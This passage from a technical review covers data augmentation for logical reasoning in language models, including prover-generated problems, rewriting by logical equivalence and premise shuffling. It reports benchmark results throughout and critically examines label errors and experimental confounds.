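Training on about a thousand human-written problems improved the model on all three outside datasets, which is impressive for so little data. The model trained on proofs scored highest on all three, but most of its gain didn't come from the proofs. On PrOntoQA, training on labels added 13.0 points and training on proofs added 15.7. On bAbI, training on labels added 13.0 points and training on proofs added 12.2, so the proof-trained model finished ahead only because it had started ahead.

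Proofs mattered more for Flan-T5-Large, an older and smaller model. Its PrOntoQA score rose from 6.5% to 33% with labels and from 5% to 41% with proofs. Since guessing gets half of PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions right, the model must have failed to give a usable answer to many of them, and much of the gain may come from better formatting. The Birds-Electricity results also suggest that natural English isn't always the best training data. ProofWriter's models, which were trained on templated sentences, did better on those questions, although they were larger and had far more training data in a similar style.

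### A prover for the skeleton, a model for the story

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, tried to match FOLIO's variety without its cost. Their program, ProverGen, has a prover work out the logic of each problem and a language model write the English. It produced a test set called ProverQA and a separate training set.

ProverGen first draws a name and a keyword, such as "Sawyer" and "elegant", and has Llama 3.1 70B write a background story of up to 150 words about them. The story doesn't appear in the finished problem, but it gives the model varied material to work from. Without guidance, models repeat themselves when they invent stories.

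ProverGen then builds the logical skeleton backward from the goal. Suppose the goal is to show that G is true. The program samples a rule that ends in G, such as "if A and B, then G", and the theorem prover Prover9 works out which truth values for A and B support the goal. Here both must be true. B can become a stated premise, while A must be derived from another rule. The program might sample "if C, then either A or D, but not both", which requires C to be true and D to be false. It can then establish that D is false with "either D or E, but not both" and the fact E. It stops when the chain has the planned number of steps.

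The program then adds two kinds of distractor: facts about another person, and rules that could lead to a fact in the proof but whose conditions can be neither proved nor disproved from the premises.

Finally, Llama replaces the letters with properties and writes out the rules, using the background story for ideas. It writes each rule in a general form, about everyone, and in a specific form, about Sawyer. If the general form conflicts with common sense, ProverGen uses the specific one. Not everyone is either a musician or a poet, but Sawyer might be. The result is this problem, lightly reworded here and with the distractors last:

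- Sawyer is a poet.
- Sawyer is either a musician or a poet, but not both.
- Sawyer is a performer.
- If Sawyer is a performer, he is skilled at dancing or a musician, but not both.
- Sawyer has charisma.
- If Sawyer has both good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer.
- Alice is a poet.
- Anyone who practices waltz or masters tango, but doesn't do both, has good dance skills.

The hypothesis is that Sawyer is a successful dancer. The proof first derives that he is not a musician, then that he has good dance skills, and finally that he is a successful dancer. The reader also has to recognize that "skilled at dancing" and "has good dance skills" are the same property, a simple example of the interpretation that natural text requires.

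ProverQA has 500 problems at each of three levels, with planted proofs of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–9 steps. For every problem, the prover confirms that the premises and distractors together give the right label, and a program checks that the names and properties in each formula appear in its sentence. The second check can't detect a sentence that includes those names and properties but misstates the formula.

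Two of the examples in Qi and colleagues' paper have this fault. In one, the proof depends on the rule that a dog called Buster is either obedient or playful but not both. Llama's sentence ends "but not necessarily both". This leaves open whether an obedient Buster is also playful, so the hypothesis that he is loving no longer follows. The correct answer to the problem as written is "uncertain", but the dataset labels it "true". In the other, a solved example for the models' prompts, the premises as written contradict each other. One states that Paola is both skilled in mathematics and artistically inclined, while the others imply that she isn't skilled in mathematics.

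Two faulty examples make the benchmark's difficulty harder to interpret, though they are too few to establish an error rate. GPT-4o scored only 50.0% on the hard problems, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct readings of the English.

### Fine-tuning on ProverQA

For training, Qi and colleagues generated 15,000 new problems. They turned the individual steps of each proof into extra questions and swapped some conclusions for random facts to get more "uncertain" answers, which brought the total to 50,000. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 of these, and trained other copies on 5,000 ProofWriter problems or on FOLIO's 1,001:

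| Trained on | ProverQA easy | ProverQA medium | ProverQA hard | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 | 79.6 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| ProofWriter | 44.6 | 55.0 | 47.2 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| FOLIO | 53.2 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 70.0 |
| ProverQA | 97.0 | 90.6 | 68.2 | 88.4 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

The gains on ProverQA itself are large, especially on the medium problems, where accuracy almost doubled. Some of the improvement may come from learning the generator's quirks. If the training data regularly uses "not necessarily both" to mean an exclusive "or", a model can learn to read it that way and score better on ProverQA, even though that reading is wrong in English.

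Outside ProverQA, the same model gained 8.8 points on each of the two template-based datasets and 5.0 on FOLIO. It finished within two points of the model trained on FOLIO, without training on any FOLIO problems. The FOLIO result is much less certain than the other two. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 140 problems, so 5 points would be seven problems. If 8.4% of these labels are wrong too, that would be about twelve wrong labels. With more ProverQA training problems, scores on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter kept rising, while scores on FOLIO went up and down. Qi and colleagues chose 5,000 problems partly because that number gave a good balance across the tests.

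They conclude that ProofWriter and FOLIO are of limited use for improving reasoning, since training on either lowered the average score on the other tests. The comparison is probably unfair to FOLIO. Because FOLIO has no proofs, the model trained on it presumably learned to answer directly, while the untrained model in the table wrote out its reasoning first. When the untrained model also answered directly, it scored 50.4% on PrOntoQA. Training on FOLIO added 13.0 points to that score, the same gain Yu and colleagues found with labels alone. The large drop in the table may therefore come mostly from losing the written reasoning, and some of ProverQA's advantage over FOLIO comes from having proofs to train on.

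That explanation doesn't apply to ProofWriter, which does have proofs. Training on it improved results on PrOntoQA and the harder ProverQA problems but lowered the score on FOLIO by 13.6 points. Training on all 45,290 ProofWriter problems gave about the same results as training on 5,000. ProverQA's more varied language and wider range of logical forms are plausible reasons for its better transfer, but the experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

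### Checking steps when the premises are incomplete

ProverGen can verify a whole problem because the premises contain everything the proof needs. Ordinary questions leave out facts needed to answer them. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a reader has to know roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. *ORACLE* (Yang, Wan and Wang, 2026) lets the language model supply such facts and uses a symbolic engine to check what follows from them.

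ORACLE has the model write each reasoning step in a fixed form: the question for this step, the facts it uses, the rule it applies, a review of both, and the result. For a question about whether Aristotle used a laptop, the facts might be that he died in 322 BC and that laptops date from the 20th century, and the rule might be that nobody uses things invented after their death. In a first round of training, the model learns this form from those of its own solutions that follow it and reach the correct answer.

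In the second round, the model proposes nine candidates for each step and keeps the best three, each of which leads to three candidates for the next step. It translates each candidate into the language of the engine, Pyke. If Pyke can run the step, the candidate earns 3 points and Pyke's result goes into the text. If it can't, the model judges the step and awards 2 points or none. Either way, the model adds 5 points if the step looks like a feasible way forward. Solutions that end in the correct answer become training data. ORACLE also trains the model to prefer steps that Pyke could run over alternatives it couldn't.

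These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. "Self-rewarding" is a rival method in which the model scores its own complete solutions. The last column gives the share of steps that Pyke could run in the first iteration, and all figures are percentages:

| Test | Untrained | Self-rewarding | ORACLE without engine | ORACLE | Steps run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 94.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 82.7 |
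| ProofWriter | 53.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.0 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 45.2 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 74.2 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 55.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 30.3 |
| StrategyQA (questions like Aristotle's) | 89.9 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.8 | 24.4 |

ORACLE works fairly well as a whole, and the results for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B are similar. Its symbolic engine, Pyke, contributes little. Removing it lowered scores by an average of about 0.6 points across the three models and six tests. This is unsurprising because the scoring system gives 8 points to a promising step that Pyke has run and 7 to one supported only by the model's judgment. On StrategyQA, Pyke couldn't run three quarters of the steps, usually because the facts or rules were too complicated or badly formatted to translate.

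Even when Pyke runs a step, it confirms only that the result follows from the facts and the rule. If the model had written that Aristotle died in 1995, Pyke would have accepted it. Yang and colleagues also don't report holding out any of the six datasets as an unfamiliar test, so their gains are weak evidence of transfer.

### People, models and templates

The three ways of writing logic problems in English compare like this:

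| | People (FOLIO) | Model over a prover's skeleton (ProverQA) | Templates (ProofWriter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Varied and mostly realistic, with 4,351 different words | Varied, but the rules can be contrived | Repetitive, with about 100 different words |
| Label reliability | 8.4% of validation labels wrong | Correct for the formulas; unknown for the English | Correct unless the program has a bug |
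| Cost | About 41 minutes of work per problem | A few model calls and prover runs per problem | Almost nothing |

A drawback of realism is that a model can sometimes answer from what it already knows. ProverQA's invented people reduce this risk. When Qi and colleagues deleted the general rules from 60 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, so it had mostly been using the text.

A mistranslation does more harm in ProverQA than in FOLIO. FOLIO's writers could judge a conclusion by reading the English, so a label can be correct even when the formula is wrong, as in the Bonnie example. ProverQA's labels come from the formulas, but the model is given only the English version of the problem. If the two differ on a premise that the proof needs, as they did for Buster, the label is likely to be wrong, and a model trained on the proof learns from an invalid step. Templates avoid this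 because somebody can check each one once and reuse it thousands of times.

Checking the sentences of a model-written corpus needn't take as much work as writing FOLIO did. Brunello and colleagues used Gemma 4 to check each formula against its sentence and generate a replacement for any it flagged as wrong, then simulated a perfect human reviewer who started with the doubtful cases. On FOLIO, the reviewer had to check only 20% of the items to bring the formulas to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% when reviewing the original data in random order. On MALLS, 5% was enough. The same procedure could be run on ProverQA, keeping the formulas fixed and correcting the sentences.

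## Rewriting problems by logical equivalence

FOLIO's writers and ProverGen created new stories, but starting from existing text takes less work. A program works out a sentence's logical form, applies a law of logic to it, and turns the result back into English. If the law is an equivalence and both translations are right, the new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one, so the problem keeps its label.

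### Four laws and a near miss

Let F be "Charlie is blue" and G be "Charlie is kind". In symbols, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if ... then" and ≡ "is equivalent to". These are the four laws that matter most here:

| Law | Formula | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | (F → G) ≡ (¬G → ¬F) | If Charlie is not kind, he is not blue. |
| Implication as "or" | (F → G) ≡ (¬F ∨ G) | Charlie is not blue, or he is kind. |
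| Double negation | F ≡ ¬¬F | It is not the case that Charlie is not blue. |
| Commutativity | (F ∧ G) ≡ (G ∧ F) | Charlie is kind and blue. |

A truth table checks a law by listing every combination of true and false. F → G counts as false only when F is true and G is false:

| F | G | F → G | ¬G → ¬F | G → F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
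| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The contrapositive matches the original in every row. The last column is the converse, "If Charlie is kind, he is blue", which differs from the original in the two middle rows. For example, if Charlie is kind but not blue, the original is true and the converse is false.

The converse uses the same words as the original, while the contrapositive adds two negations. A model that judged by similar wording would therefore pick the wrong one, which makes the converse a useful negative example. Contrastive training pairs a good match with a bad one and trains the model to score the good one higher. If the two scores are s⁺ and s⁻, training reduces the loss

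−log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))].

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.05 when the good match leads by 3.

### Two sets of exam questions

Three systems apply these ideas to multiple-choice exams. *ReClor* (2020) is a set of 6,138 questions from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. Each question has a short passage and four options. Some questions can be answered from the options alone, so the 1,000 test questions are divided into 440 easy ones with this fault and 560 hard ones without it. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 questions that experts wrote for China's civil service examination. Its test set has 651 questions, so one percentage point is six or seven questions.

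Deduction is only part of what these exams test. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) report in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* that about 6% of ReClor's questions ask what the passage implies. Many others ask for a hidden assumption, a flaw, or a fact that would weaken the argument.

### LReasoner: adding what the passage implies

Wang and colleagues built LReasoner, which they illustrate with a ReClor passage about typing. People with no keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and people who can't use a computer can't write essays with a word processor. The correct option is that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has some keyboarding skills. With K for keyboarding skills, C for using a computer and W for writing the essays, the reasoning is:

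1. The passage gives ¬K → ¬C and ¬C → ¬W.
2. By contraposition, C → K and W → C.
3. Chaining these gives W → K, the correct option.

LReasoner finds phrases with a grammatical parser and connects them into formulas using a list of fewer than 20 keywords, such as "unable", "if" and "unless". It then applies contraposition and chaining, puts the results that are relevant to an option into an "if ... then" template, and adds them to the passage. Chaining isn't an equivalence, because W → K doesn't imply the two statements it came from, so its result can safely be added to the passage but can't replace those statements.

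This part of LReasoner also runs at test time. In the typing example, the program does all the deduction and the model only has to match an option to an added sentence, so a better score is not evidence that the model has learned to reason.

The contrastive part trains the model to score the correct answer higher with the original passage than with an altered one. To make the altered passage, the program picks one formula from the original at random and deletes it, reverses it or negates part of it, then writes out the result. On ReClor, RoBERTa scored 55.6% without LReasoner, 58.3% with the added sentences, 61.0% with contrastive training, and 62.4% with both. The full system raised RoBERTa's LogiQA score from 35.3% to 40.6%.

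Much of the contrastive gain didn't depend on logic. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated passages as the negative examples, RoBERTa scored 58.2%, and when they deleted a random sentence, it scored 58.9%. So these crude negatives produced 3.3 of the 5.4 points. Some of the logical negatives may also be mislabeled. If the program alters a formula that the answer doesn't depend on, the altered passage still supports the answer, but training treats it as if it didn't.

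### AMR-LDA: editing a graph of the meaning

LReasoner's keywords and templates limit the sentences it can handle. *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a graph of each sentence's meaning, called an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). Nodes in the graph stand for concepts, and labelled arrows stand for the relations between them. Separate labels mark conditions and negation.

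To contrapose "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever", the AMR-LDA system swaps the two halves of the sentence's graph and negates each. A second model turns the new graph into "Alan isn't kind if Bob isn't clever". AMR-LDA makes negative examples by adding or removing a negation, as in "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever", or by picking an unrelated sentence. It doesn't deliberately include the converse as a negative example.

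Bao and colleagues made 14,962 pairs, half of them equivalent, from artificial sentences about 23 people and animals. They trained models contrastively on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on each exam. RoBERTa-large went from 53.2% to 56.9% on ReClor and from 34.5% to 38.1% on LogiQA. DeBERTaV2-XXLarge, a similar but larger model, went from 70.5% to 77.6% on ReClor but only from 39.6% to 39.9% on LogiQA.

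AMR-DA, an earlier method that edits the graphs at random instead of by logical laws, served as a control. It raised DeBERTa's ReClor score to 75.9%, a gain about three quarters as large as AMR-LDA's. With RoBERTa, its gain was only a fifth as large as AMR-LDA's, so the RoBERTa results are stronger evidence for the logical edits.

Using more laws didn't reliably help either. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training examples, DeBERTa scored 81.8% on ReClor's validation questions after training on contraposition alone and 78.8% after training on all four laws. On LogiQA, training on all four laws did better, with 40.6% compared with 32.3% for contraposition alone.

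### LFC-DA: searching for formulas

*LFC-DA* (Li, 2025) separates the logic from the wording. A parser turns simple sentences into propositional formulas, which treat whole statements as units and have no "all" or "some". A program then applies rules from a library to find new formulas, following each path until it reaches a depth limit or finds nothing new, then backing up. GPT-4 and DeepSeek translate the formulas into English.

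The library deliberately includes invalid rules, such as one that turns a statement into its converse. Any path that uses an invalid rule is labeled 0, and a path with only valid steps is labeled 1. One-way implications supply more negative examples, since "F and G" implies F but F doesn't imply "F and G".

This labelling can be wrong when two invalid steps cancel out. Reversing F → G, which is invalid, gives G → F. Contraposing that gives ¬F → ¬G, and a second reversal gives ¬G → ¬F, which is the contrapositive of the original. The path is labelled 0 although its first and last formulas are equivalent. The search keeps only one copy of each formula, so the stored label could depend on which path it tried first. A truth table would show directly whether two formulas are equivalent.

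The training set has about 8,000 pairs, but they come from only nine starting statements, with seven styles of wording for each logical form. After contrastive training and fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 59.7% on ReClor and from 35.4% to 40.1% on LogiQA. Nearly all of the ReClor gain was on the hard questions, where accuracy went from 37.9% to 47.1%. These results come from a single random seed.

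LFC-DA appears to beat both older systems, but the comparison is shaky. Each paper tested LReasoner's augmentation method with RoBERTa on ReClor, and the results differ widely:

| Tested by | RoBERTa alone | With LReasoner's augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 55.6 | 61.0 | 5.4 |
| Bao and colleagues | 53.2 | 53.7 | 0.5 |
| Li | 54.1 | 57.9 | 3.8 |

Wang and colleagues altered passages from the exam itself, while the later papers used the method to make separate training pairs, so the experiments aren't exact repetitions. Still, their results vary by more than LFC-DA's lead over either competing method.

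### New rules, but not deeper proofs

An equivalent rewrite adds no information to a problem, because exactly the same conclusions follow from the old and new premises. A model might therefore seem able to learn only new wording from it.

Rule-based rewriting can teach a model new inferences. Once a program has contraposed a premise, modus ponens alone may not be enough, so a model that learns to give the same label as before has to learn modus tollens or an equivalent inference. Ordinary training on deduction doesn't seem to teach this. *RobustLR* (2022) found that fine-tuning RoBERTa and T5 on deductive datasets didn't teach them what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and negation stayed hard even with training data that suited the test better.

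Bao and colleagues ran the most direct test by rewriting rules in PARARULE-Plus. On two-step problems with the original rules, RoBERTa-large scored 100% after either AMR-LDA or LReasoner's augmentation. With rewritten rules, it scored 99.7% after AMR-LDA and 74.0% after LReasoner's method. Some of the new rules, such as "There are no dull people who are not rough", fell outside AMR-LDA's four laws, so the model was probably not just recalling patterns. But there is no score for RoBERTa without augmentation, so the gap may exist because AMR-LDA made the model more robust or because LReasoner's method made it less robust.

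The pessimistic view is mostly right about depth. Suppose a program contraposes both of Charlie's rules. The reasoner still goes from blue to kind to young, using modus tollens twice. In a calculus without modus tollens, each rule needs an extra step to contrapose it back, so the number of steps rises from two to four, but the chain of facts about Charlie stays the same length. An equivalence law can't lengthen that chain because doing so takes additional premises, which a generator can supply.

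Rewriting also complicates proof-generation augmentation. Rewriting a premise doesn't change the label, but it may invalidate a stored proof, because a step that cited modus ponens is no longer valid as written. A program would have to derive the proof again. The three systems avoid this problem because they train on scores and answers, without proofs.

### Where the rewrites go wrong

Translating text into logic and back is inexact, although the equivalence laws themselves are exact. Wang and colleagues checked 50 ReClor questions by hand and found that LReasoner identified only 48.9% of the logical expressions.

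AMR-LDA's published examples include outright errors. It turned "If the bald eagle is small, then the mouse is not small" into "The bald eagle isn't small, unless the mouse is small". On the usual reading of "unless", the new sentence means that if the eagle is small, the mouse is small too. (LReasoner did no better with the same sentence, producing "If it is not small, then it will be not the bald eagle".)

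AMR-LDA's version of double negation uses an antonym to avoid repeating "not", so "The bald eagle is strong" becomes "The bald eagle is not weak". These sentences are not equivalent, because an eagle of average strength is neither strong nor weak. A template for one of AMR-LDA's test sets has a more basic fault. It treats sentences like "If Alan is not kind, then Bob is not clever" and "If Bob is not clever, then Alan is not kind" as equivalent, but the second is the converse of the first and does not follow from it.

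Other failures occur because "and" and "if" in English don't always mean what they mean in logic. In an example from Bao and colleagues, Sarah wakes up early, has coffee and stretches, and commutativity is used to move "woke up early in the morning" to the end. The order makes no difference in logic, but readers of English usually take it to be the order of events. Similarly, some English sentences with "if" don't state a condition, so their contrapositives don't follow. "If you are hungry, there is soup in the kitchen" doesn't mean that if there is no soup in the kitchen, you aren't hungry.

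In closed-world data, contraposition can change the label even when the translation is perfect. In one PARARULE-Plus example, Alan is tall and tall people are quiet, so "Alan is quiet" is true. The rule is rewritten as "If someone is not quiet then they are not tall" and the label stays the same, which is correct in classical logic. Under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, however, Alan would count as not quiet, because no rule now concludes that anyone is quiet. The rewritten rule would then imply that he is not tall, which contradicts the premise. A program should therefore contrapose rules only where the labels follow classical logic.

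Some of these errors are easy to catch automatically. *DualGuard* (Li and Zhao, 2026) uses the solver Z3 to check each rewrite whose original has a reliable logical form, and then uses a semantic checker to examine the meaning and the label. Rewrites of sentences without a reliable form get only the semantic check, so the sentences with the most difficult logic receive the weaker test. Models trained on the checked data beat BERT without augmentation on all seven tasks.

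### Evidence from newer models

The gains from contrastive training on equivalent pairs come from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are all encoders (text classifiers) and small by current standards. The experiments on newer models test something slightly different.

Bao and colleagues tested AMR-LDA on GPT-4 only by adding rewritten sentences to its prompts. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.2% on ReClor and from 53.9% to 58.1% on LogiQA. Random graph edits produced about half of the LogiQA gain. In the same experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on ReClor fell to 24.8%, no better than guessing, when it was asked to reason step by step. A drop that large suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring. Some of the added text was also garbled, such as "Whether you have keyboard skills at all or can't use a computer".

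Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with AMR graphs inserted next to the sentences. On LogiQA, the graphs lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points in three comparisons and raised it by 1.5 in the fourth. These results weaken the case that current models need help identifying how the parts of a sentence relate, but they don't test AMR-LDA, which trains models on rewritten sentences without the graphs.

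Nguyen and colleagues also explain why an earlier study had found large benefits from such graphs. That study's text-only model scored 35.5 on a standard inference test where even BERT reaches about 91. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each condition, most of the advantage disappeared. Gains of a few points over RoBERTa could also depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline.

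Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* that current models still often change their answers when the rules are rewritten, so something like equivalence training is still needed. Their method, LoGIST, converts each problem into a decision diagram, a graph that checks one fact after another until the answer is settled. If the order of the facts is fixed, equivalent formulas over the same facts produce the same diagram. A small network learns by contrastive training to give similar codes to diagrams of the same shape, and the language model receives the code along with the text.

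LoGIST made answers more consistent and improved results on unfamiliar logical forms. But it also gives the model a summary of the logic, which ordinary training on rewritten sentences doesn't provide, so we can't attribute the improvement to the rewrites alone.

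## Shuffling premises and proof steps

Premises in a list are implicitly joined by "and", which is commutative, so a program can reorder them without changing what follows from them. This is very easy to do because it needs no parser, prover or translation. It is worth doing only if premise order affects how well a language model reasons, and the effect measured in 2024 was large.

### How much premise order mattered

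Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, adapted SimpleLogic, whose problems need only modus ponens. Every hypothesis in their test was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave a completely valid proof, so guessing labels did not help. The test had 200 problems for each number of required rules from 4 to 12. They wrote each problem in 15 versions, combining five rule orders with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules, for a total of 27,000.

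They described each order by its Kendall's tau, which compares it with the forward order, the one in which the proof uses the rules. For each pair of rules, check whether the two come in the same sequence as in the forward order. If C pairs do, D pairs don't, and there are n rules, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Tau (τ) is 1 for the forward order, −1 for its exact reverse, and about 0 for an order unrelated to the proof. If Charlie's three premises appear in the order 3-1-2, one pair is in sequence (1 before 2) and the other two are reversed, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

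These are the percentages of valid proofs on problems with 12 rules and no distractors:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the forward order, and the two weaker ones solved almost no problems in any other order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved away from the forward order. GPT-4-turbo usually did better with the exact reverse than with a partial shuffle, perhaps because the reverse order suits reasoning backward from the goal. Order mattered less for shorter proofs and more when the problems included distractors.

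The most common mistake was inventing a fact. The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they often wrote that its condition held anyway. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers with the forward order and 30.0% with the reverse. The forward order gives fewer occasions for this mistake because each rule's conditions are already established by the time the model reaches it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is either the left-to-right design of language models or patterns learned from their training text.

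Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in grade-school mathematics. When they reordered the sentences of 220 word problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This is a harsher test than random shuffling, because a program tried different sentence orders for each problem until one made a model fail. The researchers based their rewritten version on that order if it left the answer unchanged.

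### Working out which steps can move

The obvious remedy is to train on shuffled problems. He and colleagues call their version order-centric augmentation. The premises need only a random shuffle.

Shuffling proof steps takes more work than shuffling premises, because most datasets supply only labels. He et al. gave GPT-4o-mini the premises, their logical formulas and the correct label, and had it write a solution. Because the label was given, a solution could reach it through a bad argument. In a second pass, the model listed the premises and earlier steps that each step used. These lists form a dependency graph.

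To find valid orders, the program first takes all the steps that depend on no other step and arranges them in every possible way. It then does the same with the steps that depend only on those already placed, and repeats until none are left. Every order it finds is valid, but it can miss other valid orders. In the longer proof that Charlie is quiet, the program would start with "kind" and "rough" in either order, then add "young" and "quiet". It would never produce the third valid order, kind-young-rough-quiet, because it places "rough" in the first round, before "young".

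He and colleagues measure how freely a solution's steps can move with the Topological Freedom Index. For a solution with m steps,

index = number of valid orders / m!

where m! is the number of orders there would be if no step depended on another. Suppose one step derives that Charlie is young, another derives that he is rough, and a third uses both to conclude that he is quiet. Three steps have 3! = 6 orders. Only the two that put "quiet" last are valid, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. The four-step version of this proof has three valid orders out of 24, for an index of 0.125.

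The index depends on length as well as structure. A straight chain has only one valid order, but its index is 0.5 with two steps and 0.04 with four. The index also can't lie between 0.5 and 1. If one step depends on another, swapping the two turns any valid order into an invalid one, so at most half of all orders can be valid.

He and colleagues found that 44.0% of their RuleTaker solutions had an index between 0.9 and 1, as did 27.0% of those for LogicNLI, a generated dataset from 2021. Those solutions must have an index of exactly 1, which means that none of their steps depends on any other. Some may consist of a single step, which is all an easy RuleTaker question needs. Others are probably lists of separate observations instead of proofs. He and colleagues concede that the quality of the solutions may need improvement. FOLIO's solutions were more tightly connected, and half had an index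 below 0.1.

### What the shuffled copies added

He and colleagues trained three models on about 1,000 problems from FOLIO, RuleTaker or LogicNLI, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. They added one shuffled copy of each problem, or of each solution that had another valid order. These are the average accuracies over the three datasets, in percent, with the test premises in their original order:

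| Model | Labels only | Plus shuffled premises | With solutions | Plus shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Shuffling premises helped in every case. Llama-3-8B's score on RuleTaker, for example, rose from 70.65% to 81.70%. Shuffling proof steps added less, about 2 to 3 points on average. For Llama-2-13B and Mistral, adding solutions to the training data raised scores more than shuffling premises did. Llama-3-8B was the exception, since adding solutions lowered its LogicNLI score from 54.4% to 42.2%.

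More shuffling did not always improve accuracy. In an experiment on RuleTaker with up to five shuffled copies of each problem, accuracy on the original order rose from 77.3% with one copy to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. Accuracy on shuffled tests peaked at four copies. Shuffling both premises and steps lowered 15 of 18 scores compared with shuffling steps alone, by about 2.2 points on average, which cancelled most of the benefit. He et al. think the model struggles to match up two kinds of reordering at once.

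They also shuffled solution steps at random, without regard to dependencies. Scores fell most on FOLIO, as its low index would suggest. On the shuffled FOLIO test, Llama-3-8B scored 7.6 points lower than with valid orders and Llama-2-13B scored 4.7 points lower, although Mistral's score barely changed. The average loss over all models and datasets was only 1.9 points. Models trained on randomly shuffled steps still scored slightly higher than those trained without shuffling, which is odd if the benefit comes from learning which orders are logically valid.

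### Reasons to doubt the explanation

Most of the gain from training on shuffled premises must come from something other than learning to disregard order, which should have helped most on shuffled tests. Llama-3-8B gained 7.8 points on problems in their original order and 7.2 points on shuffled ones. The models trained on labels alone already weren't very sensitive to order, since their average scores on the two tests were never more than two points apart.

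Shuffling may help because it reduces exact repetition. He et al. compared models after the same number of training steps, and shuffling still came out ahead, so longer training doesn't fully explain the gain. But at that point the model trained without shuffled copies has seen each of its thousand problems word for word about twice as often, and may have begun to memorize them. If so, any harmless variation might help as much as a new premise order. Training on paraphrased copies would have been a good test of this.

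Some of the comparison models also seem to have learned nothing. After training on labels, Mistral scored 52.9% on RuleTaker, which has two labels, and 25.2% on LogicNLI, which has four. Guessing would score about the same. Premise shuffling raised both scores by about 18 points, but repeating the original training might have done the same.

The results also vary erratically with the degree of shuffling. He and colleagues sorted shuffled copies into ten ranges of tau, measured relative to the original order, and trained a separate model on each range. If the degree of shuffling mattered, accuracy should change gradually from one range to the next, but in three neighbouring ranges Llama-3-8B scored 75.9%, 64.3% and 74.8%, and Mistral scored 69.1%, 51.0% and 69.0%. He and colleagues infer that Llama-3-8B learns best from nearly reversed premises and the other two models from premises closer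 to the original order. With so few training examples, chance is a better explanation. It could also explain the drop at five copies, which is smaller than these differences.

Each model was trained and tested on problems from the same dataset, so even if all the gains are real, they don't show whether the benefits of shuffling transfer to deeper proofs, new rules or problems from another generator.

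Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, ran a more informative test, though on arithmetic. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on two- and three-step problems and tested it on one to four steps. When the sentences in the training questions always followed the order of the calculation, the model did well on that order and much worse on random or reversed ones. Training on shuffled questions gave strong results in all three orders. Adding solutions with other step orders, without changing the questions, gave only minor improvements, which agrees with the smaller gains from step shuffling above. Yao and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to their shuffled questions, so shuffling may not account for all of the improvement. Still, their setup makes it clearer why shuffling would help, because the model had come to rely on the fixed, convenient order of the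 original training data.

### Sentences that can't be moved

Generated premises are easy to shuffle because each sentence makes sense by itself, whereas sentences in ordinary writing often depend on earlier ones. Suppose a problem begins "Charlie is blue. He is also big. Dave is white." If a program moves the second sentence to the end, the reader will take Dave to be the big one. If the problem also includes the rule that big people are rough, the original premises entail "Charlie is rough" but the shuffled ones don't. The shuffled copy is still labeled "entailment" when it should be "neutral."

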